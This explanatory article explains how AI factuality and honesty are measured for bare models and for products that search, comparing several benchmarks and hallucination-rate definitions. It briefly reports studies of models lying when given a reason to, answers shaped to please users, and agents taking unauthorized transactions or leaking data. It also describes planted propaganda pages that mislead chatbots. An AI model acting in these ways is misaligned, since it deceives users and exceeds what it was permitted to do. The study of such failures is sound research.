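# Measuring the honesty of AI: the model alone and the deployed system with search and tools

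## What is the difference between testing a model and testing a product built on it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most people use a model only through a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, in which a company has connected the model to a search engine and other tools, added hidden instructions before the user's message and filtered the output. A researcher who wants to know how often AI produces falsehoods can therefore test either the *bare model*, which is the trained weights without search, tools or a product's added instructions, or the *deployed system*, which is the full product. In a *closed-book* test the model must answer from memory, while in a *search-enabled* test it may look things up, and the same model can do well on one and badly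 on the other.

### From the question to the answer on screen

One example is the question of when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born, which is the worked example in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for the Claude models. No company documents every step from question to answer, so some of the steps below come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Anthropic starts every conversation in its web, desktop and mobile apps with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company uses the published version for some chats with web search turned off and does not publish the versions it uses with search on. Outside testers therefore have no official copy of the instructions for search-enabled chats. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the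 published text omits the tool descriptions that the model also receives.

Next, a router may choose which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends most questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports tests of a new model or product.) The router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and whether the user explicitly asks it to think hard. Users who exhaust their allowance get smaller versions of both models. Two people who ask the same product the Shannon question may therefore get answers from different models.

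The chosen model then either answers from memory or issues a search request. According to Anthropic, the model searches for news, prices and other facts that change, and answers directly when the facts are established. This distinction is evidently not sharp, because in the company's example the model searches for a birth date from 1916, which looks like an established fact. The product's developer can use the system prompt to change when the model searches.

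The request contains a query that the model wrote, here "claude shannon birth date". According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more queries and sends some of them to outside search companies. The user's approximate location and saved memories can affect the wording. This hardly matters for Shannon's birth date, but when the question is about nearby restaurants, a user who once mentioned being vegan will get different evidence from one who did not.

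The retriever, the component that finds documents, returns the Wikipedia article on Shannon. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model first writes and runs a short program to discard irrelevant material, and anything discarded by mistake can't be used in the answer. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, then uses the question and the remaining text to draft a sentence saying that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The sentence comes with a link and an excerpt of at most 150 characters from the cited page. In Anthropic's example, the excerpt contains Shannon's dates but breaks off in a list of his professions, before any mention of Petoskey. The full article may well confirm the town, but a reader who stops at the excerpt has evidence only for the birth date.

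Filters come last, though some also check the earlier steps. They will let a birth date through unchanged but may flag a question about a software vulnerability, and some products then switch to another model. The user finally sees prose with clickable citations, which OpenAI warns can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

In a closed-book test, the tester puts a question to one fixed model, using a prompt of their own, and the model drafts an answer. The test leaves out the product's system prompt, the router, the decision to search, the search query, the retrieved pages, the filters and the links.

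A model tested with tools may still behave differently from the product built on it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), notes that the company ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its programming interface (API), and that ChatGPT may answer slightly differently because its system prompt and tools differ. One added instruction can make a large difference. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which models worked in realistic office applications and OpenAI counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorized transactions and leaked data. Adding the policy that tells the deployed agent when to ask for the user's approval reduced the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. These tests measured harmful actions rather than false statements, but they suggest that a gap between model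 and product measured for one model may not hold for the next.

Closed-book tests are still worth running. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but OpenAI notes that many API requests use no browsing tool, so software that other firms build on the API can pass on errors the model makes without search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) add in *AA-Omniscience* that stored knowledge helps a model search, since a model that misreads an acronym will write a poor query.

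### Truthfulness, honesty and groundedness

Even if the Shannon answer is false, the system may not have been dishonest. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as *truthful* if what it asserts is true, and *honest* if it asserts only what it believes. An evaluator therefore checks truthfulness by comparing the system's assertions with the facts, and honesty by comparing them with its beliefs. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a standard for AI, partly because it requires no account of what belief means in a machine. They also saw a loophole in honesty, since a system rewarded in training for a convenient falsehood may come to believe it and so pass every honesty check.

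*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's answer to neutral questions as a workable stand-in for its belief, provided the answer stays the same when the questions are repeated. It then raises the same matter in a prompt that creates a reason to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement. A second model extracts the position each reply takes, and a program compares the results. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, even if it happens to be true, while a belief that contradicts the facts counts only as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty, if anything, fell (−0.60). A high score for factual accuracy is therefore poor evidence of honesty.

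When a system retrieves documents, it also matters whether its answers are *grounded*, meaning supported by the documents supplied to the model. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, tests this by giving the model a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Automated judges disqualify replies that do not fulfil the request and count the rest as accurate only if the document fully supports them. The score does not depend on whether the document itself is correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding, closed-book recall and search separately, and the rankings differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on grounding (74.2% to 69.0%) but lower on recall (63.2% to 76.4%).

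An answer can be true, grounded or honest without being all three. Suppose the page retrieved for the Shannon question has a typo that gives the year as 1915, and the model copies that year and links to the page. The answer is false, but it is grounded because the page supports it. It is also honest if the model would give 1915 again when questioned neutrally with the page still in its context. If the model had instead ignored the page and written 1916 from memory beside the same link, the answer would have been true but ungrounded. If the model would give 1916 when questioned neutrally but wrote 1915 because the user seemed to want it, the answer would be dishonest even though the page supports it.

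The MASK method is hard to apply to a system with search, because what the model "believes" depends on whether the tester asks before or after the search. Without the retrieved page, the same weights might answer 1916. Ren and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts that present new evidence, because these may change the belief that the test has to hold fixed. Every search adds new evidence, so an honesty test of a deployed system would have to elicit the belief after retrieval, with the same pages in context.

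### What SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain

Short factual questions are a common way to measure the bare model, because short answers are easy to grade. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have a single indisputable answer. One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). One person wrote each question and its answer, and a second person answered it independently. The team kept the question only if the two answers agreed and at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. Because the questions were selected to be hard, a model's error rate on SimpleQA is not an estimate of its error rate on everyday questions.

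A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, a reply is incorrect if it names the right footballer but adds that another man perhaps scored too. After a third person had answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* to address wrong labels, duplicates and an uneven mix of topics.

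AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. An automated agent drew the questions from authoritative sources. The model gets no documents or tools, and is told to answer only if confident because a wrong answer is worse than none. Each response gets one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty is graded as not attempted, meaning the model abstained. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell for that reason alone.

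### Three rates under one name

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that a copy of the announcement archived about three hours later showed 2%, and that the figure was 4.2% again by the following evening. OpenAI attributed such changes to noise and to the exact version and setup tested. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card omitted even the number of test items. Readers of the announcement could not tell what the rate was a percentage of, and at least three denominators are in use.

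The simplest error rate is the *per-question rate*, wrong answers divided by all questions. Artificial Analysis instead divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including partially correct answers and abstentions. This can be called the *per-miss rate*, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* still uses it. For long answers, the *per-claim rate* is false claims divided by all claims.

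SimpleQA results for two small OpenAI models show how much the per-question and per-miss rates can differ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the shares of right, wrong and abstaining replies. SimpleQA has no grade for partial answers, so *p* is zero.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Per-question rate | Per-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 26/78 = 33% |
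| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 75/76 = 99% |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini because it guesses. OpenAI argues that scoreboards that count only right answers encourage guessing, since a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while a model that admits ignorance scores nothing. Both hallucination rates are lower for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but neither tells a user how far to trust an answer that the model does give. That requires dividing errors by attempted questions only, which gives an error rate of 54% (26 of 48) for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76% (75 of 99) for o4-mini.

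The choice of denominator can also change which model looks better. In the SimpleQA table of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports the per-question rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions), which it labels "hallucination rate". On this measure, o3 scores 46% and gpt-5-main 47%. The per-miss rate divides wrong answers by only the questions the model did not answer correctly. That rate is 100% for o3, because its 54% correct answers leave no room for abstentions, and 87% for gpt-5-main, which answered 46% correctly.

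The per-miss rate measures restraint but is easily misread as a measure of reliability. A model that got 99 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a per-miss rate of 100%. In the original results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions (26% of the 84% it missed), more than it got right. The 4% that Gemini 4 Carbon now scores, the lowest on the current version, also covers only the questions it failed to get right, and a model that always abstained would score zero.

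### Grading long answers claim by claim

Most real answers are longer than a name or a date, and results on short questions are not enough to tell how accurate a model's longer answers are. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions both singly and inside longer requests, and found that the answers systematically disagreed. A model may give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life.

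To grade long answers, OpenAI had its o3 model list all the factual claims in each reply that were relevant to the prompt. Further runs of o3, with a browsing tool, looked up the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The per-claim error rate is the share of claims that are wrong. It depends on how much a model writes as well as how much it gets wrong, because adding safe, obvious facts raises the total number of claims and so lowers the rate.

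Error rates also differ depending on whether one counts claims or whole replies. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers prompts representative of real conversations. For o3, 12.7% of claims contained an error, and 22.0% of replies contained at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the newer model, the shares were 4.5% and 4.8%. The older model's error rate was nearly three times as high by claims and more than four times as high by replies. For Astra, OpenAI reports the share of replies with any error, using conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. It cautions that these rates should be far higher than those in ordinary use.

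The grader is a weak point in these tests. When people independently checked claims from the production conversations, they agreed with OpenAI's automated grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on OpenAI's own reading of the disputed cases. In the tests on long answers, o3 was both the grader and one of the models under test. A grader that browses is also a model with a search tool, so if it finds the page that gives Shannon's birth year as 1915, it may mark the false date as true.

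## How much does search reduce measured error?

To measure the effect of search directly, researchers can give one model the same questions with and without a search tool and compare the errors. The prompt, reasoning effort and grader should stay the same so that search is the only difference. In comparisons from 2025 and 2026, search removed from under a third to about nine-tenths of the measured errors. Much of that variation comes from differences between the tests rather than the models.

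### What late-2026 models get right from memory

The closed-book score is the baseline. Artificial Analysis asks each model the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The per-miss rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. At maximum reasoning effort, this rate is 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

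The company also publishes a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. That makes it possible to work out how many of all the questions each model got wrong:

| Model (reasoning effort) | Right | Wrong | Per-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | between 65% and 79% | between 12% and 21% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
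| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

The approximate figures are derived from the published ones. For example, Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and per-miss rate of 50% imply an accuracy of about 65%. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on its accuracy ranking, second behind Fable 5.2.

Argon makes very few false statements but leaves half of the questions without a right answer. Fable 5.2 answers far more of them correctly but is wrong about six times as often. A search tool would reduce measured error only by replacing wrong guesses with right ones, as it would have to do for Fable 5.2 and the OpenAI models. For Argon, it would mostly turn abstentions into answers.

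Even without tools, these rates depend on more than the model's weights. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2's entry is labeled "Default Fallback", so a second model may have answered some of the questions after a filter was triggered. The rates also do not always improve from one release to the next. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

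### Short questions that a search engine can answer

Search has its largest measured effect on short factual questions. Without the web, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% wrongly. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model was 95.1% accurate with web search, so wrong answers fell from 40% of the questions to at most 4.9%. The two results come from separate reports and the settings may differ, but the drop is too large for that to matter much.

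SimpleQA is close to a best case for search, because Wei and colleagues favored facts that models remember badly but that anyone can look up. Search would improve the score by less on questions that users had actually typed into ChatGPT, because the model would already know the answers to many of them and many others couldn't be settled by any single page.

Artificial Analysis runs a newer paired test that compares the search services developers can connect to a model. It keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes only the service. The model is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort, with one tool that sends a query and another that fetches a page. Artificial Analysis reports that the comparison covered 27 products from 14 providers by November 27, 2026. The score is the average of accuracy on AA-Omniscience, accuracy on BrowseComp, and a DeepSearchQA score that penalizes both missing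 and wrong items.

Artificial Analysis gives the model a score of 33 when it answers from memory. In an earlier snapshot of its leaderboard, which had 13 entries, Perplexity Search ranked first at its medium setting, with a score of 80. It scored 79 at its high setting, so the more expensive setting does not always score higher.

Search may not account for all of that 47-point gain. The model gets a single attempt in the baseline run but can work in several steps in the search run, and the extra steps may help by themselves. The questions in BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA were also written for systems that can browse, so a model working from memory is bound to do badly on them.

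The score also does not show how many answers were false. Artificial Analysis uses accuracy here instead of its hallucination rate because accuracy is easier to compare between services. Another good reason to avoid the hallucination rate, which is the share of misses that are false answers rather than abstentions, is that it can rise even when a model makes fewer false statements. Suppose a model working from memory gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. With search it gets 90 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 5. It now makes half as many false statements, but its hallucination rate has risen from 20% to 50% because it has only 10 misses instead of 50. For the same reason, the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show how often the model is wrong once it can search.

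### Long answers with browsing on and off

For long answers, the clearest comparison from a developer of models with and without browsing is now more than a year old. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models both ways on two public sets of prompts. The FActScore prompts are requests for biographies of notable people. The LongFact prompts, written by a language model, are requests for detailed answers about particular objects, such as a person or a place, or about broad concepts. OpenAI used o3 to grade the replies claim by claim, as described earlier.

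On FActScore, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong with browsing off and 1.0% with browsing on, so browsing removed nearly three-quarters of the errors. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family's error rate gets down to about 1% on LongFact without browsing, so search could lower it by about one percentage point at most.

Switching to a better model reduced errors at least as much as adding browsing did. OpenAI reports that o3 made more than five times as many factual errors as gpt-5-thinking, both with and without browsing. If that ratio holds for FActScore alone, o3 with browsing got more than 5% of its claims wrong, compared with 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking without browsing.

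The reliability of such small percentages depends on the grader. OpenAI reported 75% agreement with human checkers for its production-conversation grader, but that grader worked differently, so the figure is only a rough guide to the grading here. A grader that marks 1.0% of claims as wrong can't be raising many false alarms. The greater danger is that it misses errors, and it may miss more of them in the browsing run, where the same false web page can mislead both the model and the grader.

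### HalluHard: answers that must cite their sources

Biographies of notable people are easy to look up and check. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard, published in February 2026, to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools. One is whether a witness may testify that a defendant had announced plans to visit his mother in a distant city. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30. The medical questions draw on published guidelines such as those of NICE, the British health institute.

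Each conversation has three turns. The model under test answers the seed question, then two follow-up questions from a second language model, which plays the user and reads the conversation before asking each one. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

An automated judge then checks the citations. It extracts the claims that come with a source and samples five from each reply. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of web search, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. It then checks for two kinds of failure. A *reference failure* means the cited source does not exist or the model has described it wrongly. A *content-grounding failure* means the source does not support the claim. A claim with either failure counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA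 paper, by Wei and colleagues, for the statement that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The reference passes because the paper exists, but the claim is a content-grounding failure because the paper required answers that do not change over time.

The judge has to open the sources because search engines return only snippets, which can break off too early, as the Shannon excerpt did. To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten replies. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. SAFE, an older and widely used checker that reads only snippets, agreed on 94.0% and 81.8%. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions, so the judge is not far behind a second human reader. All ten replies answered research questions, so its accuracy may differ in law and medicine.

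Coding answers rarely cite anything, so for them the judge reads the whole reply and looks for uses of software that does not exist, such as a call to a function that the pandas library lacks. One invented item makes the whole reply count as a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues ran two models both with and without search, using the default search settings of each company's API:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
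|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The average combines three per-claim rates with one per-reply rate, so it is not a percentage of either claims or replies. Moving from GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, to the full GPT-5 lowered the average by 13 percentage points, less than half the reduction from adding search to Opus 4.5.

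The benefit of search varied widely. It was largest for research and medicine, where models working from memory failed on at least three-quarters of their claims. With search, the error rate rose for Opus on coding and for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases. Each figure is based on at most 600 replies or 1,500 claims, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but there is no sign of a large gain in either case. On the legal questions, reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's error rate more than search did. The rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 33.5% with it, and adding search brought no further improvement.

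On the research questions, search reduced reference failures, in which the cited source does not exist, from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Content-grounding failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. A claim whose source does not exist usually fails on content too, so part of the drop in content-grounding failures reflects the drop in reference failures. Subtracting reference failures from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a real source that does not support them. This share fell by half for Opus, from 45.4% to 22.6%, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2-thinking, going from 47.2% to 46.2%. GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement therefore came almost entirely from citing fewer nonexistent sources.

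Fan and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. GPT cited research papers more often than Claude, which cited more encyclopedic pages. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read, and that advantage would be smaller for a user who needs the primary literature.

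HalluHard measures whether the cited source supports an answer, so a true statement about a medical guideline counts as a hallucination if the model attaches the wrong document. A model without search has to produce its citations from memory. With search, the share of Opus's cited claims that failed a check against the source fell from 60% to 30%, but the number of false claims may have fallen by more or by less.

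The paired results cover only two models, both now about a year old. Fan and colleagues left out a search-enabled Gemini because their judge could not open the links it returned, and the open-weight models' APIs had no built-in search. These results are weak evidence of how well a late-2026 model reads what it finds.

### Do rankings from memory carry over?

In HalluHard, GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower average error than Opus 4.5 without search but a higher one with search. A buyer who relied on the results without search would therefore have picked the model with the higher error for a product that searches.

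The FACTS Leaderboard from Google DeepMind gives further reason to expect such reversals, since Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on recall but lost to it on grounding. Cheng and colleagues also test search and how well models answer questions about images. Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, runs every evaluation, and most of the prompts are private so that developers cannot train on them.

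The leaderboard's main number, the FACTS Score, is the simple average of the four accuracies, so it can rise even when one of them falls. Gemini 3 Pro gained 13.2 points on recall and lost 5.2 on grounding, which is an improvement when the two are weighted equally. A company that wants a model to summarize its own contracts would care mainly about the drop in grounding.

But FACTS cannot measure how much search adds, because its memory and search tests use different questions. A model that scores 20 points higher on the search test has not necessarily gained 20 points from searching. Measuring the gain requires running the same questions with and without search, as Fan and colleagues did.

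### Why the gains differ

Expressed as the share of errors removed, the paired results look like this:

| Test | Model | Error from memory | Error with search | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (questions not answered correctly) | gpt-5-thinking | 45% | 4.9% | 89% |
| FActScore (claims that are wrong) | gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |
| Artificial Analysis search comparison (points short of 100) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 67 | 20 | 70% |
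| HalluHard (average rate) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% | 50% |
| HalluHard (average rate) | GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% | 29% |

Models remember obscure facts badly, which leaves more errors for search to correct, but such facts are also harder to find. Fan and colleagues tested models' memory with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but little-known ones, such as works shown in local galleries. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess wrongly on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contain no trace of an invented title but just enough about an obscure real one to make a guess worthwhile. Search should therefore help most with facts that a model half remembers and that some accessible page states plainly, which are common in SimpleQA. It should help less with a detail in the middle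 of a rarely cited paper, which is just as hard to remember, because the model has to find the paper, open it and read it correctly.

Errors are harder to correct with search in long answers than in short ones. One good page can establish a birth date, but an essay with twenty claims may need twenty different passages, and the model can add claims faster than it can look them up. In the legal conversations, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with reasoning switched off and 920 at high effort, and each additional source was another opportunity for error. Errors also recur in long conversations, where between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later ones. It is easier to admit ignorance on short questions, and the models abstained much more often on them than in open-ended answers. The FActScore biographies are also long, but gpt-5-thinking made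 very few errors in them, presumably because so much has been written about their subjects.

About 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, so a system that scores 95.1% is within about two points of the highest score it could legitimately earn. This saturation limits what the test can show, because two search products could both score 95% and still differ widely on harder material. LongFact has the same problem even without search.

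Relative and absolute figures can also rank the same results differently. Search reduced gpt-5-thinking's errors on FActScore by 73% and GPT-5.2-thinking's errors on HalluHard by only 29%, but the absolute reduction was 2.7 percentage points on FActScore and 15.6 on HalluHard. When a model already makes few errors on a test, its developer can truthfully advertise a large relative reduction even if search prevents fewer than three wrong claims in every hundred.

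## When does search make answers worse?

In HalluHard, search slightly raised the error rate of GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding. Those increases may be due to chance, but other experiments have found larger harms and shown how they arise. Most of these harms begin when search retrieves an irrelevant or false page.

### Relevant pages without the answer

A search often returns pages that are on the right topic but do not settle the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text *sufficient context* for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A page stating only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the page also states that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes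 sufficient. The answer does not have to be true, so a page with the wrong birth year for Claude Shannon would still count as sufficient context for a question about when he was born.

The definition needs no answer key, so a model can label questions by whether they have sufficient context. People labeled 115 pairs of questions and documents, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same label to 93% of them. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label three public test sets. FreshQA comes with web pages that people chose to support the answers, yet only 77.4% of its questions had sufficient context. In Musique, where a model must combine facts from several passages, the share was 44.6%.

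Models abstained less once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. On FreshQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them. FreshQA's questions are about facts that change over time, so a model without the web has good reason to decline.

Models that were given documents abstained less often, which helps when the documents contain the answer, but they also answered when the documents did not contain it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Google's Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when it had no documents and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. This comparison may overstate the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those with insufficient documents, which were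 probably harder. The prompt may also have contributed to the wrong answers, since it required the reply to end with "The answer is:" and did not mention declining as an option.

Documents reduced the share of HotpotQA questions that Mistral 7B got wrong from 60.4% to 44.2%. On this third test set, the model had abstained on only 7.6% of questions when it answered from memory. Insufficient documents are therefore a greater risk for a cautious model, which has more abstentions that can become errors.

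### When new errors outweigh corrected ones

The overall effect depends on how often the retriever finds enough. Let *s* be the share of questions with sufficient context, *e*₁ the share of those questions that the model answers wrongly, and *e*₀ the share it answers wrongly when the context is insufficient. The error rate over all questions is then:

*E* = *s*·*e*₁ + (1 − *s*)·*e*₀

Suppose a model answering from memory gets 40% of questions right and 20% wrong, and abstains on the other 40%. With search, it has sufficient context for 70% of the questions. It gets 5% of those wrong, and 60% of the questions without sufficient context. Its error rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%, slightly higher than the 20% from memory. More than four-fifths of the errors with search come from the questions without sufficient context.

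The same model could now answer about two-thirds of all questions correctly, up from 40%. It would give roughly 18 more right answers for each additional wrong one, which most users would accept. The change would be a net loss only where a wrong answer does at least 18 times as much harm as a right answer does good, as could be true of questions about drug doses.

Setting *E* equal to the closed-book error rate *c* gives the break-even point, *s* = (*e*₀ − *c*) / (*e*₀ − *e*₁). In the example, this is 40/55, or about 73%. Search adds errors if the retriever finds sufficient documents for less than that share of questions. With *s* fixed at 70%, search would reduce errors only if *e*₀ fell below 55%.

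Joren and colleagues measured *e*₁ and *e*₀ on the 115 hand-labeled questions, 54.8% of which had sufficient context. The formula gives the last column:

| Model | Wrong with sufficient context (*e*₁) | Wrong with insufficient context (*e*₀) | Wrong overall (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
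| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 29.6% |

Claude made the fewest errors when the retrieved documents were sufficient, but GPT-4o made fewer errors than Claude overall. Claude would have made fewer than GPT-4o if the retriever had found sufficient documents for more than about 69% of the questions. The sample is small, but it illustrates how a model's error rate with search depends on the quality of the search.

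### False pages that override correct memory

A page that contains a false answer counts as sufficient context, so the errors it causes raise *e*₁ rather than *e*₀. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models copy such false answers. They asked six models more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document in which they had changed the answer. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with variants that ranged from plausible to comical.

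GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time when its own answer was right and the document's was wrong. Claude Opus, a model from early 2024, did so 31.3% of the time. Both accepted about 90% of the documents that corrected their mistakes, so Opus was not simply ignoring the documents.

Models were most likely to adopt a false answer from a document when it was plausible. When asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o answered Kharkiv from memory, but the right answer is Simferopol. GPT-4o copied a document that gave Sevastopol, another city in Crimea, but when the document gave "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol. Models were also more likely to keep their own answer when they had assigned it a high probability. GPT-4 followed documents less when it was allowed to use reasonable judgment than when it was told to follow them strictly, so a product's developer has some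 control over this kind of error through the prompt.

Despite these rates, search can still improve accuracy on average. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% with an unaltered document. With a false document, it kept its correct answer about a third of the time, which would leave it right on about 15% of all questions. On these figures, GPT-4o would do better without documents only if more than roughly 60% of them were false. Wu and colleagues note that their test contains many more false documents than a real system would encounter.

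Most of their results also come from tests with a single document, while a search engine returns several. GPT-4o adopted the false answer 58.2% of the time when given only the false document, and 38.3% when given four similar documents as well. But extra documents also make correct information harder to use. Opus answered 93.9% of questions correctly with one correct document and 84.3% with four others added. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) likewise found in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that longer retrieved text brings in irrelevant material that makes the answer worse.

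### Propaganda and planted pages

False pages are most likely to outnumber true ones when a false story is new, because its creators can publish many pages about it before anyone has checked it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks chatbots about ten such claims. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard tests each claim with neutral, leading and malicious prompts. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of replies in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The company blames web search, because chatbots that used to decline to answer now take their answers from unreliable pages, some planted by Russian influence operations.

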